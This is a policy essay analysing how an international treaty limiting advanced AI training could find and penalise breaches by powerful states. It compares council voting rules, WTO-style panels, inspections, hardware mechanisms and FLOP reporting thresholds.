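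The council can also change some of the treaty's limits by majority, including the permitted size of a training run, so the other members could outvote the United States on these limits as well as on whether it has broken them. The United States could not easily recover its veto later, because *Article XIV* allows changes to the voting procedures only by an amendment that every party accepts.

### Two seats and a veto each

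In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team published the second draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It keeps much of the book treaty's text, including the 24-hour deadline for access. But its Executive Council starts with only two members, the United States and China, and it drops the book treaty's conference of all the parties, which oversees the budget and elects council members.

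Article III of the MIRI draft requires consensus for "all proactive Executive Council decisions" but does not define "proactive". Article X separately requires consensus for challenge inspections. A finding of breach almost certainly needs consensus too, since the draft gives the council no other way to decide.

If China has the same suspicion under this draft, it starts by notifying the United States, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If the answer does not satisfy China, it can ask the council for a challenge inspection. If the United States objects, the inspectors stay out. China can then ask the council to find that the United States broke the agreement, but the United States can block that finding by objecting again. Under the draft's dispute procedure, the council needs a finding before it can demand more monitoring, make the United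 States give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend that other states take action.

States other than the United States and China cannot veto a finding against themselves. The council's two members could find Brazil in breach without giving it a vote, though either could also block the finding. The United States and China can therefore each block a finding against themselves or an ally, the two kinds of veto that mattered in the OSCE. The council can admit more members, but each new member would also have a veto.

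| Decision | What it takes under the book treaty | What it takes under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection | Eight of 15 votes | Agreement of the United States and China |
| Choice of inspectors | Approval by the accused state and the complainant | Approval by the accused state and the complainant |
| Finding of breach | A majority | Agreement of the United States and China |
| Appointing the head of the technical body | A two-thirds majority | Agreement of the United States and China |
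| Changing the voting rules | Acceptance by every party | Agreement of the United States and China |

The MIRI draft also has no fallback if the two states disagree about the budget or the head of its technical body, so the body may be left without money or a director. The OSCE's budget and the WTO's Appellate Body show how a state can use such vetoes to weaken an institution without blocking any particular finding.

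### A borrowed inspection with the opposite default

Scher and colleagues write that they modelled the MIRI draft's challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and they quote the right of every party to request one. Under that convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it. The MIRI draft reverses this default by requiring both council members to agree to an inspection. The book treaty also reverses it, though less drastically, by requiring eight members to vote for the inspection.

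If the chemical weapons rule had been copied into a council of two, each state could have inspected the other on request. The rule excludes the complainant and the accused state from the vote, so if China requested an inspection in the United States, nobody would be left to block it. The MIRI draft cites the hundreds of on-site inspections that followed the START I nuclear treaty between Washington and Moscow, so this arrangement may be less unacceptable to both states than it sounds.

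The draft already limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one party's territory, a safeguard that would suit such a system. Under the consensus rule, the limit does little for the United States or China, since either can refuse any inspection.

Scher and colleagues call challenge inspections "a critical function", because states that doubt they can detect cheating may cheat themselves. Letting the two states most able to build superintelligence refuse these inspections is hard to reconcile with that function. The veto does the most harm at hidden sites, which are the reason for challenge inspections. It does less harm at declared data centres, where the draft provides for continuous monitoring and the council does not have to approve each visit.

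### Where disagreement stops the training

Elsewhere in the MIRI draft, disagreement can prevent a state from training a model. Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), a measure of total computation. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so either side can block a run by refusing.

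The United States and China therefore each need the other's consent to carry out a medium-sized training run, but either can veto a finding that it carried out an illegal one.

The head of the technical body can tighten the training thresholds at once if waiting would be dangerous, but this emergency change lapses after 30 days unless both council members approve it. Either member can also veto the technical body's decisions. If the body ordered the United States to pause a training run because a model was showing worrying abilities, the United States could probably veto the order.

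Article II of the MIRI draft makes a breach easier to prove by providing that unauthorised AI development beyond the agreed limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". China would have to show that the United States had exceeded a limit without permission, but would not have to prove what it intended. The book treaty contains the same presumption, and a majority of its council could apply it. The MIRI draft's council cannot apply it to the United States without American agreement, but Article XII allows another state acting alone to rely on it.

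### Acting without a finding

Article XII of the MIRI draft lets a party take "Protective Actions" when there is "credible evidence" that another state is breaking, or is about to break, the agreement in order to develop superintelligence. These actions may include cyberattacks, the seizure of AI chips and military strikes on data centres, but they must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, a state should first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China also have vetoes.

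Article XII does not require a finding of breach or specify who decides whether the evidence is credible, so China would decide for itself. It could not get the council to approve an inspection of an American data centre over American objections, but it could claim a right under the treaty to destroy the building. The United States would already have promised not to treat a "measured" action as a provocation or take reprisals for it.

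China would have to publish a statement giving its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping, but the statement would not have to include its evidence. The council would then review whether the attack was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. This finding would also need consensus, so China could block it, just as the United States could block a finding that it had broken the agreement.

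Snapback did not require a finding against Iran either, but it could restore only sanctions the Security Council had already adopted. Article XII sets no fixed penalty, and a mistake could start a war between nuclear powers.

Scher and colleagues reply that "no agreement can prevent a party from taking protective actions" it considers necessary for its own security. They think stating the threat openly strengthens deterrence and lets a treaty limit how states carry it out. They also chose deadlines of hours and days, hoping states would wait for a ruling before acting. This could work when the accused state is not on the council, but waiting achieves little when the United States or China is accused, because the accused state can veto the ruling.

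The threat might make the veto less useful to a guilty state. If the United States refused an inspection, China could treat the refusal as further evidence, so the United States might admit inspectors to avoid sanctions or an attack. But a government may also refuse because the site contains military secrets. If China misread such a refusal, it could attack a site where nobody had broken the agreement. The United States might also doubt that China would attack a nuclear power, and then the threat would not persuade it to admit inspectors.

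### Why the drafters kept the veto

Scher and colleagues say that the council's rules reflect "underlying geopolitical realities". They argue that no agreement would work without the United States and China, and that powerful states will join only if doing so serves their security and economic interests. These states also want to give up as little national autonomy as possible. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort and receive everything the technical body learned. A state that can judge the evidence and respond on its own has less need for a formal finding.

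They give two further reasons, which apply mainly to changing the rules. A small council can update the agreement quickly as the technology changes, and requiring consensus makes it harder to relax the limits under short-term pressure. Neither is a strong reason to let the United States veto an inspection of its own territory. A treaty could keep both vetoes over the training limits and let a majority of a larger council decide whether a state had exceeded those limits.

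Recent diplomacy supports the view that China would resist majority rule. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals for limits as a trap. They would probably be at least as suspicious of a council on which the United States, Britain and France all had permanent seats. The United States already objects to being bound by WTO judges.

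Another reason is that in a dispute between a council's only two members, removing the accused state's veto leaves the complainant to decide alone. Majority rule becomes possible only with a third member, whose vote would then decide every dispute between the other two.

#### Approval rights over the chips

States face a similar choice if they try to enforce a treaty through hardware. In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose fitting AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor. A state could use it to prove to other states what a chip had been used for, or to guarantee that the chip would not run certain jobs.

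Changes to the rules on these processors would need approval. Aarne and Petrie present consensus among designated "approvers" as a protection against abuse, and consider supermajority voting as an alternative. A major state would probably insist on being an approver. Under a supermajority rule, other governments could outvote it and restrict the chips that its companies and armed forces relied on. The new rule would take effect in the hardware even if the state rejected it, whereas a state that loses a vote in an ordinary treaty body can at least refuse to comply.

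A veto over rule changes is less damaging than a veto over findings, because the chips can keep enforcing an old rule if the approvers cannot agree on a new one. Aarne and Petrie suggest a baseline set of rules as a fallback. In one version for countries that do not trust each other, rival blocs each supply a processor and the device locks if the two give different results, so neither bloc has to persuade the other that a breach has occurred.

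States would still have to decide whether accusations of tampering or secret chips were true. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to look for both, and assume that the prospect of retaliation would deter states from either. The technology is also unfinished, and Scher and colleagues estimate that mechanisms secure enough to withstand covert attacks by capable states would take two to five more years to develop.

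### The case for majority rule

The book treaty bases its council's decision-making on that of the IAEA's board. The board's 2025 vote against Iran shows that a majority can make a serious finding about a dangerous technology. But Iran had promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the United States and China never made that promise, so the board has not had to judge the most powerful states on the same question.

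The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent. The United States and China both joined it without getting a veto in its Executive Council. However, neither considered chemical weapons essential to its security, and both may consider advanced AI essential.

Majority rule would also protect states outside the two-member council. If superintelligence built anywhere threatens everyone, as Scher and colleagues believe, then India or Germany has as much reason as China to want an American site inspected. Under the MIRI draft, they can request an inspection but cannot vote for one. The United States and China might also tacitly agree to overlook each other's breaches. The Tribune argues that commercial competition between them may limit such collusion, but rivals can still both want to avoid inspections.

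A council of fifteen would give a complainant such as China a reason to show its evidence, because it would have to convince seven other governments that its suspicion was sound. Some of those governments might then support sanctions. Under the MIRI draft, China does not have to convince any other government before it acts under Article XII. On a larger council, a complainant that could not find seven supporters would have some warning that its evidence was weak before it considered a strike. Governments may still vote with their allies regardless of the evidence, and eight votes would not prove that an accusation was true.

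## Could a finding against an AI-developing state be made near-automatic?

Drafters could make a finding against the United States or China close to automatic on paper. The two draft treaties instead leave the finding to a council of governments. A treaty on the WTO's model would have an independent panel make the finding, and its report would be adopted unless every member objected. The accused state would have few ways to prevent a finding, although it could still keep inspectors out of its data centres and defy the penalty.

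### A duty to report large training runs

Suppose that 15 states, including the United States and China, sign a treaty that requires each to report any training run above 10^25 FLOP before it begins, but still allows the run. This obligation is lighter than the bans in the two drafts, and a panel would only have to decide whether a run was that large and whether the state had reported it.

A number also leaves less to argue about. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason why arms control treaties often use numerical limits, such as the 150-kiloton cap on underground nuclear tests that Washington and Moscow agreed in 1974. The figure of 10^25 FLOP is within the range that others have suggested. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which ban runs above a limit set between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. Three of these four also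 set a lower level at which a run needs monitoring or a licence, and in two of them that level is 10^25 FLOP.

The amount of computation is only a stand-in for danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses it because AI safety is too poorly understood for states to agree on a more direct test. A panel might therefore find a state in breach over a harmless model, or clear a state that had trained a dangerous model with less computation.

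The treaty would also need rules for counting operations. A developer could split a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP into halves and report neither. It could also do the arithmetic in a less precise number format. Scher and colleagues deal with this by counting operations in two ways and using the higher total. Even with such rules, a panel would have to judge whether two runs were really one.

### Where the accused state could try to stop the case

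Suppose the United States suspects China of an unreported run. The procedure gives each step a deadline and a default, so that it can continue if China refuses to take part.

| Step | Time allowed | How China might try to stop it | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 10 days to answer | Not answering | The United States can go straight to a panel |
| Choosing the panel | 5 days | Refusing to agree on names | A lottery chooses |
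| Paying the panel | None needed | Blocking the budget | The panel uses money that members paid in when they joined |
| Investigation and report | 60 days | Refusing access | The panel reports the refusal as a separate breach |
| Review of the law | 30 days | Keeping reviewers' seats empty | The report stands |
| Adoption | 10 days | Objecting | The objection goes on record |
| Penalty | Immediate | Defying it or leaving the treaty | The other members apply it, if they are willing |

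Several of these defaults come from the WTO. Under its rules, a complainant can request a panel at once if the accused state doesn't answer a request for talks within 10 days. Copying other WTO rules would leave openings for a veto. The WTO adds a name to its list of possible panellists only with the members' approval, so one objection can keep someone off. It also pays panellists' expenses from a budget that the members have to agree on.

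In this treaty, each member instead puts two people on the list without needing approval, and they stay there until that member replaces them. Nobody from the complainant or the accused state can serve in their dispute. A lottery picks a panel of three from the rest of the list, so the choice doesn't depend on an official whose own post might be vacant. If the loser asks, three more people from the list review the panel's legal reasoning. If they don't decide within 30 days, the panel's report takes effect, so the loser can't block it by appealing to a body that is unable to rule.

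Access is harder to secure. WTO members "should" respond promptly and fully when a panel asks for information, which is a weak duty even for trade statistics. China might refuse to open a data centre or hand over its records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a treaty could define refusal to cooperate as a violation. The panel could then find China in breach of that duty without entering the data centre. The finding would be sound, but other states still wouldn't know whether the training run had taken place.

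China could also leave the treaty. North Korea withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and according to *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), states can leave it with limited consequences. Drafters could require a year's notice and let pending cases continue during that year, which would preserve the finding but not make China obey it.

### Blocking a finding in councils of 15 and of two

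In this example, the council of 15 includes the complainant, the accused state, one ally that will always protect the accused state, and 12 undecided members. A council of two includes only the complainant and the accused state.

| Rule for making the finding | Who can block it in a council of 15 | Who can block it in a council of two |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | The accused state alone | The accused state alone |
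| Consensus-minus-one | The ally alone | Only the complainant |
| Simple majority | The accused state, the ally and six others | The accused state alone |
| Negative consensus | All 15 together, the complainant included | Both together, so only with the complainant's agreement |

A simple majority is eight votes, so the complainant needs seven of the 12 undecided members. If each of them independently has a 50% chance of supporting the finding, it passes about 39% of the time. That rises to 67% if each member's chance is 60%, and to 88% if it is 70%. Removing the accused state's vote doesn't change these results, because a majority of the remaining 14 is also eight.

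The accused state can block a majority finding by persuading six of the 12 to abstain, which the United States or China could easily do. Under negative consensus, its best hope, apart from pressuring the complainant, is to influence the panel.

Choosing panellists by lottery makes it difficult for a state to get a panel biased in its favour. The 15 members nominate two people each, and 26 of the 30 remain after the complainant's and the accused state's nominees are removed. Even if panellists always vote as their governments wish, an accused state with one ally would have a majority on less than 1% of three-person panels, because both of the ally's nominees would have to be drawn. With three allies, it would have a majority on about 12% of panels, as would a complainant with three allies. Panels of five would reduce that figure to about 6%.

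#### Why a council of two needs a panel

In an agreement between two states, a majority requires both, so majority rule would let the accused state veto a finding against it. Consensus-minus-one and negative consensus would both let the complainant make the finding alone.

The commission for New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, decided by consensus (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*), so each state had a veto. Russia had not met the United States in the commission since October 2021, and it stopped inspections in August 2022. The only finding against Russia was the US State Department's own declaration of non-compliance in January 2023. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty a month later.

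With a panel, negative consensus works better than consensus-minus-one. Neither the United States nor China can reject the panel's report alone, so the report stands whether it clears China or finds it in breach. Under consensus-minus-one, the United States could block a report that cleared China.

The finding would then depend on who sits on the panel. Each state could choose one member, but the third would usually decide the case. The two governments would have to agree on a list of acceptable people from other countries when they signed the treaty, before either knew which of them would be accused. They would also have to choose the third member from that list by lottery, and keep people on it until both agreed on replacements. Otherwise either state could block the panel by refusing to fill vacancies.

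### What a panel could prove

A panel could do its job best at data centres that states have declared, where *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as possible now. But audits that could reliably catch a state trying to deceive the inspectors would combine short-notice visits with continuous monitoring and tests that destroy samples of the hardware. The researchers who described this level of checking called it "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

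Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent ways to check how a state uses large numbers of AI chips. Three rely on people: national intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with staff. States could start using these fairly soon, but it is unclear how well they would work. The other three rely on security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. States could probably get round these until researchers have made substantial progress on them.

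Some of that research would give a panel almost exactly the evidence it needs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a tamper-resistant processor for AI chips that could prove a model's training had stayed below a set FLOP total without revealing the exact figure. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that rival states could both trust to record an AI cluster's traffic. But the processor is unfinished, and the recording device is only an outline design.

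#### Hidden data centres

Hidden sites are the hardest to investigate. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can usually find a data centre with the computing power of at least 10,000 H100s, a common type of Nvidia AI chip, if nobody is trying to hide it. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs distinctive cooling equipment. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. If a state conceals its sites, even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape detection.

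Those sizes are large enough to break the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in about a week. At the same speed per chip, 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in under two weeks, and 1,000 could do it in about four months. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips might remain unaccounted for even after a thorough search of company records.

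A complaint about a hidden site would therefore often start with secret intelligence. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* notes that the discovery of nuclear programmes in Iraq and Iran depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. The United States might not want to show a panel how it got its information, and Baker and colleagues point out that such evidence is hard for outsiders to check. If the panel relied on evidence China had never seen, China could fairly say it had no chance to answer it.

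Intelligence is better used to show inspectors where to look. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work. The IAEA then did its own inspections and found Iran in violation, as Wasil and colleagues recount. The treaty could likewise let secret information start an investigation but require the panel to base its finding on evidence both sides had seen. If China then kept the inspectors out of a hidden site, the panel could often find only that China had refused to cooperate.

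### When the panel is wrong

Negative consensus would make a mistaken report as easy to adopt as a correct one. Suppose a panel reaches the right answer 95% of the time, whether the accused state is guilty or innocent. If half of all complaints are justified, about 5% of its findings of breach will be wrong. But if only one complaint in ten is justified, about 32% will be wrong, because most of the accused states are innocent and the panel will wrongly find 5% of those in breach.

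The procedure therefore needs a way to discourage weak complaints. The treaty could make a complainant pay the costs if the panel judged its complaint abusive, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. It could also let the panel find a case unproven, which would lead to further checks instead of a penalty. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence first with a request for clarification, then with a closer investigation, and then with more intrusive inspection.

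A false finding about AI could do much more damage than one about tariffs. A government that wanted to bomb a rival's data centre could say that the council had found the rival in breach, even if most members had doubted the report but been unable to block it. The treaty could limit the response to an agreed list of penalties that excludes force, but a government determined to attack might cite the finding anyway.

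The risk is probably lower than under a treaty that lets each state act on its own view of the evidence, as the MIRI draft does. A panel can also clear the accused state, which makes an attack harder to justify. This works only if governments believe that panels sometimes clear states they suspect, so the "unproven" outcome and choosing panellists fairly matter more than speed.

### When the finding comes too late

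The procedure takes up to 115 days, compared with about a year for a WTO case with an appeal. Even 115 days is slow compared with the pace of AI development. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 1.4 to 3.6 during a 115-day case.

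The reporting limit would also go out of date. If changing it required consensus, any state that benefited from the old figure could block the change. The treaty could instead divide the limit by three every year unless the members agreed otherwise, which would bring it to about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP after two years. But 1,000 H100s could complete a run of that size in about two weeks, so more of the sites that satellites tend to miss would be large enough to break the rule.

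A late finding is a particular problem because the state cannot show that it has undone the breach. A government that loses a trade case can remove its tariff, and other states can see that it has. Barnett explains that nobody knows how to prove that a state has deleted every copy of an AI model. The largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, and developers routinely make many copies during training.

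One remedy is to act before the panel finishes. Baker and colleagues suggest that in extreme cases inspectors could demand that a state switch off some or all of its AI clusters during an investigation. This would be very expensive, and a rival could file complaints just to interrupt a competitor's work. The treaty should therefore let the panel, not the complainant, order a pause, and should limit it to perhaps two weeks unless the panel finds strong evidence. A pause would also affect only the clusters that inspectors knew about.

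A finding made after training has ended could still be useful, because other governments would learn that a powerful model probably exists and could ask to monitor how the state uses it. Barnett warns that monitoring use is much harder than monitoring training, because a model that needed tens of thousands of chips to train may run on just a few.

### Penalties that take effect by default

A finding may also change nothing because nobody punishes the state. Research on verification usually leaves this problem to others. Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify what should follow when inspectors detect a violation, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) says its methods are meant to detect violations rather than enforce the rules. The IAEA can only report a violation to its members and the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can veto any sanctions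 on themselves.

Some researchers have proposed penalties that take effect without a further decision. *Smart treaties* (2025) describes an agreement written as a computer program, which would automatically transfer money from an attacking state's deposit to its victim. Trusted arbitrators would still have to determine whether an attack had happened. A panel could do that job in an AI treaty, but a major AI-developing state might well decide that breaching the treaty was worth losing its deposit.

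Penalties could also apply to the chips themselves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests revoking the licences that chips would need to run, or making chips deactivate themselves. Under the design by Petrie and colleagues, a chip could stop working unless it received an update every three months or so, and a group of states could control the updates. After a finding, those states would only have to withhold the next update. But chips at a secret site would probably lack this feature, and neither the United States nor China seems likely to let foreign governments switch off its data centres.

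Trade restrictions need no new technology. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, that ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and that only three firms make the memory they need. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could therefore seriously harm even the American AI industry by cutting off supplies. They would be very reluctant to, because all three depend on the United States for their security. The same penalty would be much easier to impose on China, and China would surely point this out before signing.

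*The Manhattan Trap*, a 2025 paper, offers a more hopeful answer. It argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous for everyone that, once leaders understood this, fear of conflict might be enough enforcement. No state would want to build superintelligence if it could trust, even to a limited extent, that others were not building it. On this view, a panel report matters mainly because it helps governments judge whether that trust is justified.

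The argument depends on leaders seeing the danger the same way. If they think the first state to build superintelligence will control it and dominate the others, a finding that a rival has cheated could persuade them to race harder. Barnett thinks leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably also enforce the rules against others. That is plausible, but the penalty would then depend on political will, which the automatic procedure was supposed to avoid.

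### Would the United States and China sign?

A procedure that works this well against powerful states gives them a reason to stay out. Forethought finds that powerful states are hard to attract to bodies that decide by majority. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, failed to attract the United States without giving it extra votes. Extra votes would do little for a powerful state under negative consensus, because the complainant alone can prevent a report from being rejected.

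Inspections may be an even bigger obstacle than the voting rule. Barnett says major powers may find intrusive checks politically unacceptable, especially at military sites. He sees the START treaties as a precedent, but thinks leaders are unlikely to accept similar inspections for AI unless they come to believe that these are necessary to avoid a catastrophe.

The WTO shows that a powerful state may accept near-automatic rulings if it expects to bring complaints as well as face them. The United States and China could each use this treaty against the other. However, the United States later recovered its veto in the WTO by blocking the appointment of judges. A treaty without such an escape would be more effective, but a cautious government would be less willing to sign it. Drafters would probably have to keep the obligation small, which is another reason to begin with a duty to report training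 runs rather than a ban on them.

### Making only the inspection or the report automatic

States that reject automatic findings might accept automatic inspections, in which any member could request a visit to another's declared data centre and the council could not block it. Inspectors already have the methods for a basic visit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates remote video inspections as relatively established. It also discusses live video tours in which an auditor directs the person holding the camera.

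The same paper argues that governments could test these methods first by checking where exported chips have gone. The United States, for example, could make video inspections a condition of selling chips abroad. This would not require a treaty with China, and both governments could learn whether such checks catch violations without exposing secrets. Video inspections could show that chips had gone missing from a declared site, but they would not find hidden sites.

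Another option is to publish the panel's report automatically, without requiring the council to adopt it. The treaty could give the accused state two weeks to ask for the removal of military or commercial secrets, and let the panel decide what to cut. The report would then go to every government and the public. Because the council would not vote on the report, the procedure would work as easily with two members as with 15. If China refused access, the panel could publish that fact within days instead of waiting for the end of the case.

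Governments could use a published report to justify export controls they already have the power to impose, though it would not oblige anyone to impose a penalty. A mistaken report would be less dangerous because no council would have endorsed it. The United States and China would also give up less by agreeing to publication, since each could still reject the panel's conclusions and would lose only the ability to keep them from everyone else.
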